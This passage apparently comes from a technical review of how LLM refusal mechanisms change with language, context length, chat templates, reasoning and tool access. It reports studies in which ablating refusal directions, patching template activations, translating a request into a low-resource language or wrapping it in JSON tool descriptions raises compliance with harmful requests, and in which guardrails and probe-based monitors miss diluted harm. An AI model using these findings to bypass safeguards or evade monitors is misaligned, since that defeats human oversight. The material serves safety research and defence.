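| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 88.6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 84.6 | 92.0 |

The bottom two rows are easy to misread, because the model complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests before anyone intervened. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each intervention used up:

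Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction on Bashkir requests, this gives (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or 0.81, so the English direction has a large effect even there. For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests, it gives −1.30, because the model refused more often after the intervention than before. The Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik requests.

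Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language. That holds for Bashkir, but the table shows some effect for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a Δ of 0.63, and in English from 4.9% to 33.2%, a Δ of 0.30. The Tajik direction is a poor refusal direction, but it seems to overlap with the one that works.

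The threshold model suggests why estimation fails in languages where the model rarely refuses. If harmful Bashkir requests barely move along the refusal direction, the difference between the two averages mostly reflects other things, such as vocabulary and subject matter. The right direction may still exist, since the English one works on Bashkir requests, but it is hard to find from Bashkir prompts.

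The choice of layer may also matter. Ivanova compared the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. Bashkir's similarity to English peaked at layers 35 to 40 and Tajik's at layers 20 to 25, so a direction estimated at a different layer might have worked better.

Adding the English direction produced a similar gradient. It cut compliance from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The silhouette scores followed the refusal rates more closely in this study, falling from 0.36 for English and 0.17 for Belarusian to 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir.

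These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones. A garbled request may no longer be harmful, and any reply that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even a confused one, so the figures for the weakest languages probably overstate how much real help the model gave.

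### Where recognition breaks down

A model could comply with a harmful request because it does not register the request as harmful, or because it registers the harm and still doesn't refuse. *Minionese* covers 18 languages in four tiers, from English and Spanish down to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese, and includes an analysis of activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Llama's average compliance with plainly translated requests rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the bottom two.

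The researchers trained a probe for each language and layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. In the top three tiers the AUC was at least 0.85 from early layers onwards. The probes could therefore detect harmfulness from the models' activations even in the third tier, where the models often answered harmful requests. Swahili was the most extreme case, with Aya complying with 95% of these requests and Qwen with 96%. In the bottom tier the probes failed, and for Yoruba and Zulu they came close to chance in the late layers.

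The researchers still found a refusal step shared across languages. When they fitted five separate directions to English refusals, the first also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages on average, though much less well in Llama than in Qwen or Aya. The other four transferred poorly or pointed the wrong way. In the bottom-tier languages, even the first direction barely separated the two kinds of request, which locates the failure in the representation of harm rather than in the refusal direction.

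They also compared the directions the probes relied on. These were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones in the top tier and 85 to 90 degrees in the bottom tier. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the bottom tier's representation of harm was little more similar to the English one than would be expected by chance.

The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. A probe can show that harmfulness is readable from the activations, but not that the model uses it. If refusal simply depended on harm recognition, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The two signals were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53), but strongly negatively correlated in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68). The two-stage account, with one stage for recognising harm and one for refusing, seems right in outline, but the link between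 the stages is not yet understood.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones, and projected the result onto the same difference for English:

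retained share = (r_language · r_English) / (r_English · r_English)

A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language move the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. At layer 16, 11 of the 12 tabulated combinations of language and model were below 10%, and six were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. The Swahili and English differences had a cosine similarity of 0.46, so the Swahili difference was about 59% as long as the English one (0.273 / 0.46) and pointed only partly the same way.

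The literal wording of the translations did not explain the loss. Native speakers rewrote them to suit local usage, and the differences for the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. In Llama, for instance, the rewritten Swahili prompts retained 27.7% of the English signal, almost the same share as the literal ones.

Oppong and colleagues read these results as evidence against a universal representation of harm. They are right about the signal, at least for these languages and models, but they did not intervene on the direction, so they did not test whether it would still control refusal. Ivanova's results suggest that it might, since removing the English direction affected Bashkir and Tajik requests too. A model can recognise harm in a language-dependent step and then refuse through a later step that is shared across languages.

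In recall, by contrast, the middle of the process is the most widely shared part. Language affects how strongly the prompt engages the recall mechanism beforehand and how the answer is converted afterwards. For refusal, the language-dependent weakness comes first, so a repair would have to strengthen recognition. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) takes a related approach. Its method identifies neurons that contribute to refusal in English and trains only those neurons on matched requests in several languages, so that the model comes to use more of them in less-resourced languages.

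Anyone relying on the refusal direction in a new language should therefore test two things separately. Removing or adding the English direction tests whether the late step is still there. Only running the model on harmful requests in the new language, with no intervention, can show whether it reaches that step on its own. A monitor that reads the English direction works only if the model does, so it may register almost nothing on a harmful request in Hausa, even if adding the direction would make the model refuse.

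## Lengthening the context

Lengthening a prompt, unlike translating it, can leave every original token in place and still change how the model reaches its answer. The clearest evidence comes from entity binding, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models look up answers by position in short lists but rely on position much less in the middle of long ones.

### Three ways to find the same answer

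Take the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" A model could get from the question to "tea" in three ways:

- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the food or drink from the fourth clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" and retrieves whatever the list pairs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which leads the model to the word "tea" in the list.

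The reflexive mechanism makes sense for the question "Who loves tea?", even though it seems to require the model to have the answer before looking for it. A token can only read from earlier tokens, so "Tim" can't record its pairing with "tea", which comes later, but "tea" can. In the list, "tea" picks up a pointer to "Tim". The word "tea" in the question copies that pointer, and the last token uses it to find "Tim" in the list.

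On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore paired each prompt with a second one designed to distinguish the mechanisms. For the prompt above, the second prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first and checked which answer the model gave.

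| Mechanism the model relies on | What the copied activation carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of the three | Nothing the model uses | tea |

If the activation is copied at too late a layer, the last token already holds the partner's answer, which is also "pie", and the result would look like the reflexive mechanism. To rule this out, the researchers changed the partner so that Ann loves cod, a word that appears nowhere in the first prompt. At the layer they had chosen, the model did not answer "cod", so the activation must have held a pointer with nothing to point to in the first prompt. One layer later the model did answer "cod", so it can give an answer that is missing from the list.

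### What happens in a list of twenty

When the copied activation pointed to the first or last place in a list of twenty, the model mostly gave the answer that the positional mechanism predicts. In the middle of the list, it did so only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers there matched the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The rest clustered around the place that the positional mechanism pointed to, so the positional signal is still present in the middle of the list but is less precise.

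Which of the other two mechanisms took over depended on which item the question asked for. Most of the tasks had three items per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the question asked for the first item in the group, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it asked for the last, and on both when it asked for the middle one.

The pattern appeared in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and across ten tasks. The researchers ran only two of the tasks on all nine models, and ran all ten only on Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The figure of 20% comes from prompts on which the three signals conflict. In ordinary use they agree, and when the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the right answer, so testing its answers would not reveal that it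 relied less on position.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the item at each place i in the list:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on where in the list i_P falls. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise a single item. Their weights also vary with place.

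Suppose w_pos is 10. Near the start of the list, where the curve is narrow (σ = 1), the correct item scores 3.99 and its neighbour 2.42, which makes the correct item about 4.8 times as probable. In the middle, where the curve is wide (σ = 3), the scores are 1.33 and 1.26, and the correct item is only 1.07 times as probable. A lexical term that adds 2 to the correct item's score raises that ratio to about 8. These numbers are invented, but they show how a sharp lexical signal can compensate for a blurred positional one.

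The paper reports a similarity score of 0.95 between the probability distributions of this combined model and the language model, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. Its abstract can be misread as saying that the two agree 95% of the time. Spreading the probability evenly over all twenty items scores 0.50, and the positional mechanism alone, which points to exactly one item, scores 0.44. The 0.95 is for Gemma-2 2B on one task, but scores were between 0.92 and 0.95 on a second task and in Qwen2.5-7B. These results are good evidence about what information the model uses, but not about which attention heads read it.

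The effect of lengthening the list most closely matches the third of the four outcomes of a context shift, since the same three signals seem to be available throughout and their strengths change. For anyone relying on the short-list result, this matters in much the same way as a change of mechanism would, because an intervention on the positional signal that works on a list of three items would usually not have the intended effect in the middle of a list of twenty.

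### Number of items or length of text

A list of twenty groups is also a longer text than a list of three. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded every shorter list with filler sentences until it was as long as a list of twenty. The fillers, such as "this is a known fact", contained nothing for the model to keep track of. The model still handled the padded lists much as it handled unpadded lists with the same number of groups, so the number of groups mattered more than length.

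That control covers only the length of a twenty-group list, probably a few hundred tokens. In a separate test on Gemma-2 2B, the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups. The mix of mechanisms stayed about the same over a tenfold increase in length, then began to shift. The lexical mechanism weakened, while the positional one contributed slightly more but became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The paper describes this as a test on open-ended text, but the facts still came from templates. The test is therefore better evidence about length than about real documents, where the filler would contain competing names and facts.

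Zhou (2026) offers an explanation for the blur in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*. He measured how the residual stream at the last token changes when the question switches from one fact in a list to another, and averaged the change over many lists. When he added this average to the residual stream for a new list of four facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered from the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54%, and Llama-3.1-8B 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer. The models therefore represent each position in a list in roughly the same way across lists.

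In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses of later places lay closer together. The distance from an address to its nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variation in how reliably the model could be moved to it, after allowing for differences between models. If neighbouring addresses are nearly the same, a little noise is enough to send the model to the wrong one. Zhou used filler to separate a fact's order from its distance in tokens, and found that the addresses followed order rather than distance, clearly in Qwen and less clearly in the other two models.

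Factors other than length may also shift the mixture. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied prompts in which someone removes an object from a box. In Gemma models, the removal also affected other boxes, depending on their position, but this effect largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that newer frontier models pass a binding task that smaller models fail, and suggests that the newer models may use more sophisticated mechanisms. Nearly all of the evidence above comes from open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

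Accuracy is also a poor guide to the mechanism here. A 2024 study found that models were worst at using information in the middle of a long context. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no such dip when Claude looked up precisely specified facts in prompts that filled up to 97.5% of its context window. The positional signal may stay sharp in Claude, or other signals may compensate where it doesn't.

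### Refusal rates in long contexts

Most of the evidence on how context length affects refusal is about behaviour alone. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps by calling tools. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs with simulated tools, and each had a harmless counterpart. The researchers padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens, placed before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

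With random padding after the task, the models went in different directions:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell. The paper's abstract puts the rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, whereas the results section says it halved.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then more often as it approached its limit of 128,000.
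- GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout.

The comparisons of padding type and position use the harm score, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed and is lower when the agent refuses. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the padding was fiction and lowest when it was descriptions of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance fell faster when the padding came after the task. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more capable of carrying out harmful tasks.

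The second study, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), concerns a different kind of refusal. It filled the context with facts about a fictional universe and asked questions that contained a mistake. One question gave a star's width as 500 thousand kilometres, when the text said 412 thousand, and asked whether that was right. A model could correct the mistake, agree with it or decline to answer. Models rarely agreed with it at any context length. The table shows the percentage of questions each model declined to answer.

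| Model | 2k tokens | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 70 | 90 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 6 | 32 | 22 | 58 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen 27B | 1 | 0 | 13 | 36 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4 | 10 | 9 | 15 | – | – |

The rates rose towards each model's limit, though not at every step. Each length used different questions, which could have distorted the comparison, so Eliav also asked the same 20 questions at every length, and the rates still rose. Failure to find the facts probably doesn't fully explain the rise, at least at first. At 64,000 tokens every model answered at least 98% of direct questions about the text correctly, yet Claude Haiku declined 70% of the questions with a mistake in them. Eliav suggests that training may have taught models to abstain when uncertain, or that attention may degrade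 near the limit, but did not test either idea.

### What refusal rates leave open

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate could have fallen for several reasons. The model might detect harm less strongly when a request sits among 200,000 tokens of noise. It might detect the harm as strongly as before but have a higher threshold for refusing. Or it might have lost track of the task, which is plausible because it also failed at harmless tasks. The cause of GPT-4.1-nano's rising refusal rate is just as unclear, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Filters run by the companies that host the models may also have contributed.

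Some agents refused only after they had started calling tools, and long contexts made this more common, especially in Grok 4 Fast. These late refusals could mean that the model recognised the harm late, or that it recognised the harm at once but was slow to refuse.

A stable refusal rate as the context lengthens would not show that the mechanism had stayed the same either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that pushing activations along any of its distinct refusal directions raised the refusal rate similarly, though the refusals differed in style. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the harmfulness and refusal signals inside an open model at each length, using probes checked on long inputs, since probes trained on short inputs can fail on long ones.

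Guardrails are separate models that label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them on unsafe passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. On average, they detected 76% of the unsafe passages in texts of 256 words, but only 25% in texts of about 32,000 words. When the researchers instead filled the long texts with copies of the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, the shrinking share of the text that was unsafe, and less from length itself.

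Inside six guardrails, the token that produces the verdict gave three to five times less attention to the unsafe passage in the longest texts than in the shortest. The gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. A small set of attention heads favoured the unsafe passage over the filler at every length, although the researchers selected these heads partly for being consistent. Multiplying their attention to the passage by up to eight raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same to random heads did not help. Removing the filler raised detection by 22.5 points. This looks like the same mechanism running more weakly, but the selected heads seem to account for only part of the drop in detection. Refusals by chat models may weaken for the same reason, though the behavioural studies can't show this.

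### Choosing lengths and positions for a check

The first step is to find out how many items the model can handle. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures the number of pairs at which a model's recall falls halfway from its level on a single pair to chance. This number ranged from 3 to 24, the largest tested, across 29 open models. It was 4 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and at least 24 for a Qwen2.5 model a quarter of that size. A test with twenty items would therefore mostly measure failure in the Pythia model, but could reveal a change of mechanism in the Qwen2.5 model.

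Within the range that the model can handle, the check should vary the number of items, the length of the text and the share of the text that matters, one at a time. Padding short lists to the length of long ones separates the effect of the number of items from that of length, and repeating the relevant passage, as in the guardrail study, separates the effect of length from that of the relevant share. The filler should resemble what the model will read in use, because Hadeliya and colleagues' results depended on the type of filler. Some questions should stay the same at every length, so that the effect of harder questions isn't mistaken for an effect of length.

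The grid in *LongGuard* is a reasonable model for choosing positions. It places the passage at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through texts whose lengths double from 256 to 32,768 words. For a list, it makes sense to test the first and last items, their neighbours and several from the middle, and to report each position separately, because an average would hide the U-shape. Circuits from different positions on a list also transferred poorly in some of the tests described earlier. The question should also ask for different parts of each group, since the part requested determined whether the lexical or the reflexive mechanism took over.

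Tests on two or three items mostly sample the first and last positions, where the positional mechanism works best. A list of three has only one item in between, whereas a list of twenty has eighteen. Short lists also can't distinguish the explanations, because the paired-prompt experiment has four possible outcomes and needs at least four items for each outcome to give a different answer. With only two items, as Zhou points out, any changed answer must be the other item, whatever caused the change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism weakened steadily for middle items as lists grew from 3 to 20 items, so a check should include lists as long as those the model will handle in use.

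## Changing the chat template, adding reasoning or giving the model tools

A developer's software usually wraps each request to a deployed model in a chat template, and may also switch on a reasoning mode or attach descriptions of tools. These changes leave the request the same but alter the text around the point where the model starts its reply, which is where most research on refusal has measured activations.

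### The tokens just before the reply

A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the template tokens after the user's message can carry information about the request. In Llama 3's template, these are an end marker, a header containing the word "assistant" and a pair of line breaks. They are identical in every conversation, so any difference in their activations has to come from earlier text. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last of these tokens, and safety training has repeatedly taught it to begin refusals there.

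In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how heavily six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters rely on these tokens. They paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same length and measured, for each attention head, how much the last template token attended to the instruction and how much to the template. On harmful requests, some heads in every model shifted attention from the instruction to the template. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless instruction, but to the word "assistant" in the template when the instruction was harmful.

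The researchers tested whether the information in the template affects the outcome by patching the heads' values while running a harmful request. They replaced the values from either the instruction or the template with those from the request's harmless partner, starting with the heads that mattered most and adding more. A probe scored how inclined the model was to comply, and they expressed each change in score as a share of the gap between the two prompts. Suppose a harmful request scores −4 and its harmless partner scores 6. If patching raises the harmful request's score to 2, the effect is 6 / 10, or 0.6.

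Patching the template values in a few heads had a large effect, while patching the instruction values had little, and in most models the gap remained as the number of patched heads grew. This suggests that the last token mostly relies on a summary stored in the template. The models still use the instruction, since the template tokens can only get information about it by attending to it in earlier layers.

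The effect also showed up in the models' replies. When Leong and colleagues swapped in the harmless template values while the models were answering harmful requests, compliance rose about as much as it did under published jailbreak methods, and in some cases more, even though the wording of the requests had not changed.

Leong and colleagues propose "detaching" refusal from the template. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a probe trained at the last template token also detected harmful text in the first 50 tokens of a reply. They run such a probe on each new token and, when it detects harm, add the harmfulness direction to trigger a refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, this cut the success rates of three jailbreak methods from 62–94% to 0–12%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only two of the methods had worked before, and their success rates fell from 30% and 57% to 3% and 16%.

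### Putting the same tokens later in a reply

If these tokens prompt the model to judge the request, they might do so in other places too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) inserted the assistant header into replies from harmful and harmless conversations, at every 25th token up to 500, and recorded the activations there. Linear probes on these activations separated the two kinds of conversation with over 99.5% accuracy in models from six families. Probes on the last reply token before the header did consistently worse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, header tokens also gave a clearer signal than a generic token such as a line break.

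Inserting the header also changed behaviour. When a reply already contained 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time on each of four benchmarks. After the researchers inserted the header and let the models write up to 20 more tokens, most of the well-aligned models refused over 95% of the time. A DeepSeek model refused less reliably, although a probe at the header still detected nearly all the harmful replies. Its activations contained information about harm that often did not lead to a refusal.

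Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has already formed a judgement and the header makes it accessible. Their results also fit a simpler account, in which the model forms the judgement at the header because the header marks the start of a new reply. Either way, the signal depends on particular tokens, so a monitor that relies on them may stop working if a developer changes the template.

### Refusal inside the chain of thought

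Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, so the last prompt token no longer comes right before the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examined whether this changes where the decision to refuse happens in four open models. Three had learned to reason through distillation, which means imitating a larger model's output. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, had explicit safety training that taught it to reason about rules.

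They first generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts, then five replies from each chain, and scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Fixing the chain reduced the average standard deviation of the scores in all four models, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. For example, the standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B, which started low because it refused so consistently.

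To find where in the chain the decision falls, they resampled sentence by sentence:

1. They selected prompts on which different chains led to different outcomes, but each chain led consistently to one.
2. They let the model complete its answer ten times from the prompt alone.
3. They kept the first sentence of an existing chain and let the model write the rest ten times.
4. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

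The decision occurs where the ten outcomes begin to agree. If five of ten completions from the prompt alone are refusals, but all ten are refusals once the first sentence is included, then that sentence determined the refusal.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcomes often agreed after a single sentence. For one request, two nearly identical opening sentences led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same sentences had similar effects in another model distilled from the same teacher (0.13 and 1.00). In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes converged gradually over the reasoning chain. The experiment used prompts where the chain was known to matter, so it shows where the decision falls in such cases but not how common they are.

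Yamaguchi and colleagues also estimated two refusal directions per model, one at the template tokens after the prompt and one averaged over the chain of thought. These directions were generally far from parallel. The researchers then ablated each direction on 24 prompts that every model normally refused.

| Model | Compliance score after ablating the end-of-prompt direction | Compliance score after ablating the chain-of-thought direction |
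|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Neither direction was consistently better. The figure of 0.56 for GPT-OSS-20B probably understates the effect, because 40% of its outputs after that ablation were incomplete and counted as zero. Ablating the chain-of-thought direction also tended to reduce scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so the direction seems partly entangled with general ability.

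A refusal direction found at the last prompt token can therefore still affect a reasoning model, but it may miss much of what determines the outcome, and it can mislead. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that in the last layers, at the start of the reasoning, words such as "Okay" move towards the top of the predictions whether or not the eventual reply is harmful. A test that looks for "I'm sorry" at that point would reveal little about whether the reply will be harmful.

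The tokens that close the chain of thought need checking as well. According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a refusal probe's readings in poorly aligned reasoning models stay high through most of the reasoning, then drop sharply at the last few template tokens before the reply. Better-aligned models show little or no drop. The template tokens just before the reply therefore seem to matter in reasoning models too, even though the prompt no longer ends there.

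### What happens to refusal when tools are available

Tools bring new text into the prompt and a new way to respond, because the model can call a function instead of writing an answer. Rodríguez and colleagues separated these changes by putting each request from AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful agent tasks, into five matched conditions:

- **Plain chat:** the model has no tools and an instruction to answer in prose.
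- **Agent prompt:** the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that acts through tools, but lists none.
- **Tools listed:** the prompt describes the tools needed for the task and seven generic ones, and asks for an answer in prose.
- **Tools listed, calls encouraged:** the system prompt also tells the model to prefer tool calls.
- **Told to act:** the model has the tools and an explicit instruction to carry out the request with them.

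They wrote each instruction in three wordings and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt | Tools listed | Tools listed, calls encouraged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
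| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

All eight models refused less often when instructed to act than in plain chat, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent prompt alone had small and inconsistent effects. Listing the tools while telling the model to answer in prose accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, or 35% to 88% when the system prompt encouraged tool calls. The instruction to act added the rest. Refusal rates in chat did not reliably predict the size of the drop, since the two Qwen models refused equally often in chat but ended up 24 points apart.

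Part of the gap could come from how the researchers scored the responses. A judge model decided whether a chat reply was a refusal, while in the tool conditions the researchers checked whether the model had called the harmful function. A second judge agreed well with the first for seven models but not for Ministral-3-8B. In chat, models may also decline because they have no tools, but at most about 5% of replies to harmful requests gave that as the only reason.

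The pattern also held in a smaller test on a different kind of harm, passing on someone's private information. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% with tools. The drop was small in the Gemma models and not statistically significant in gpt-oss-20b.

### Which part of a tool description weakens the signal

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, used a similar step-by-step design on activations. They had a model rewrite each of 400 harmful requests into a harmless one, changing as little else as possible. They estimated a refusal direction from chat prompts, kept it fixed, and measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests as they changed the prompt. The table gives the AUC.

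| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the full tool prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Chat plus a role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| The same plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| The same plus descriptions of the tools | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
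| Tool descriptions with made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Tool descriptions caused the largest fall in separation, and their length explained little of it. Developers normally write these descriptions in JSON, a nested, code-like format. Rewriting them as plain text restored most of the separation, but keeping the JSON format and replacing the meaningful words with made-up ones did not. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to treat the format itself as a cue to act.

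They tested this causally by computing the average change in activations that the format produced on harmful requests, then subtracting it while Llama generated its response. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5% of the outputs unusable, so the format does affect refusal, but its effect is hard to remove without damaging the output. They got better results by first asking the model to judge the request with the tools described in plain text, then passing safe requests on in the usual format. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate from 23.8% to 70.6%.

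### A higher threshold for refusing

Rodríguez and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction separately in chat and with tools. The chat direction separated harmful from harmless requests with tools at an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, and the tool direction did so in chat at 0.73 to 0.94. Pan and colleagues reported similar figures of 0.74 to 0.82, but they describe the signal as degraded, while Rodríguez and colleagues describe it as preserved. Both descriptions are fair, because a probe can still find the signal but a monitor calibrated on chat would make more mistakes with tools.

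Rodríguez and colleagues plotted each request's refusal rate against its position along the harmfulness direction. With tools, models rarely refused at low readings, but refusals rose steeply at a higher one. In chat, most models refused across the whole range. In five of the eight models, chat refusals would reach 50% at a reading below that of every harmful request tested, so the experiment can show that the chat threshold is lower but not where it is. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

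Giving models tools shifted their activations towards the harmless end of this direction. But they moved about as far along random directions, so the shift does not show that tools specifically suppress the perception of harm. Refusal with tools was also easier to disrupt than refusal in chat, even on requests that a model refused in both settings.

### Testing whether different neurons do the work

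A raised threshold is compatible with the same neurons doing the same job. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore tested the neurons directly:

1. They took four consecutive late MLP layers and estimated one harmfulness direction per layer from chat and tool prompts together.
2. For each neuron, they measured how much more it pushed the residual stream along that direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately in chat and with tools.
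3. They ranked neurons by the difference between the two settings. The neurons at one end contributed mainly with tools, and those at the other end mainly in chat.
4. On requests not used for the ranking, they ablated each set in each setting, replacing activations with their average on harmless requests.
5. They measured how far the harm signal fell at the final layer and compared the result with ablating random neurons that made similarly large contributions.

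The comparison holds the setting fixed and varies which neurons are ablated. Suppose the harm signal in chat is 10, and ablating the chat neurons lowers it to 6 while ablating the tool neurons lowers it to 9. If ablating the tool neurons lowers the signal more than ablating the chat neurons when the model has tools, each setting depends more on its own neurons.

All seven dense models showed this pattern in both settings for sets of 800 neurons or more. The eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no consistent result. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. The effect was weakest for Qwen3-8B with tools, where the average difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. The chosen neurons also had more effect than the random ones.

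The same test on attention heads did not clearly separate the two settings. In 8 of 28 comparisons, ablating the other setting's heads reduced the harm signal more than ablating the setting's own. Other heads may compensate for the ablated ones, which would make any difference between the settings harder to detect.

For this test, the researchers picked the neurons that differed most between the settings, so the result shows that the difference is reproducible and reaches the final layer, but not how much of the mechanism differs. Correlations between all the neurons' contributions are a better measure of that. They were 0.96 to 0.98 between two halves of the requests in the same setting, and only 0.11 to 0.45 between settings. It would also help to know how much the contributions change after a shift that barely affects refusal, such as adding the agent prompt. The test also measured the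 harm signal, not refusal itself.

### Keeping the threshold and the components apart

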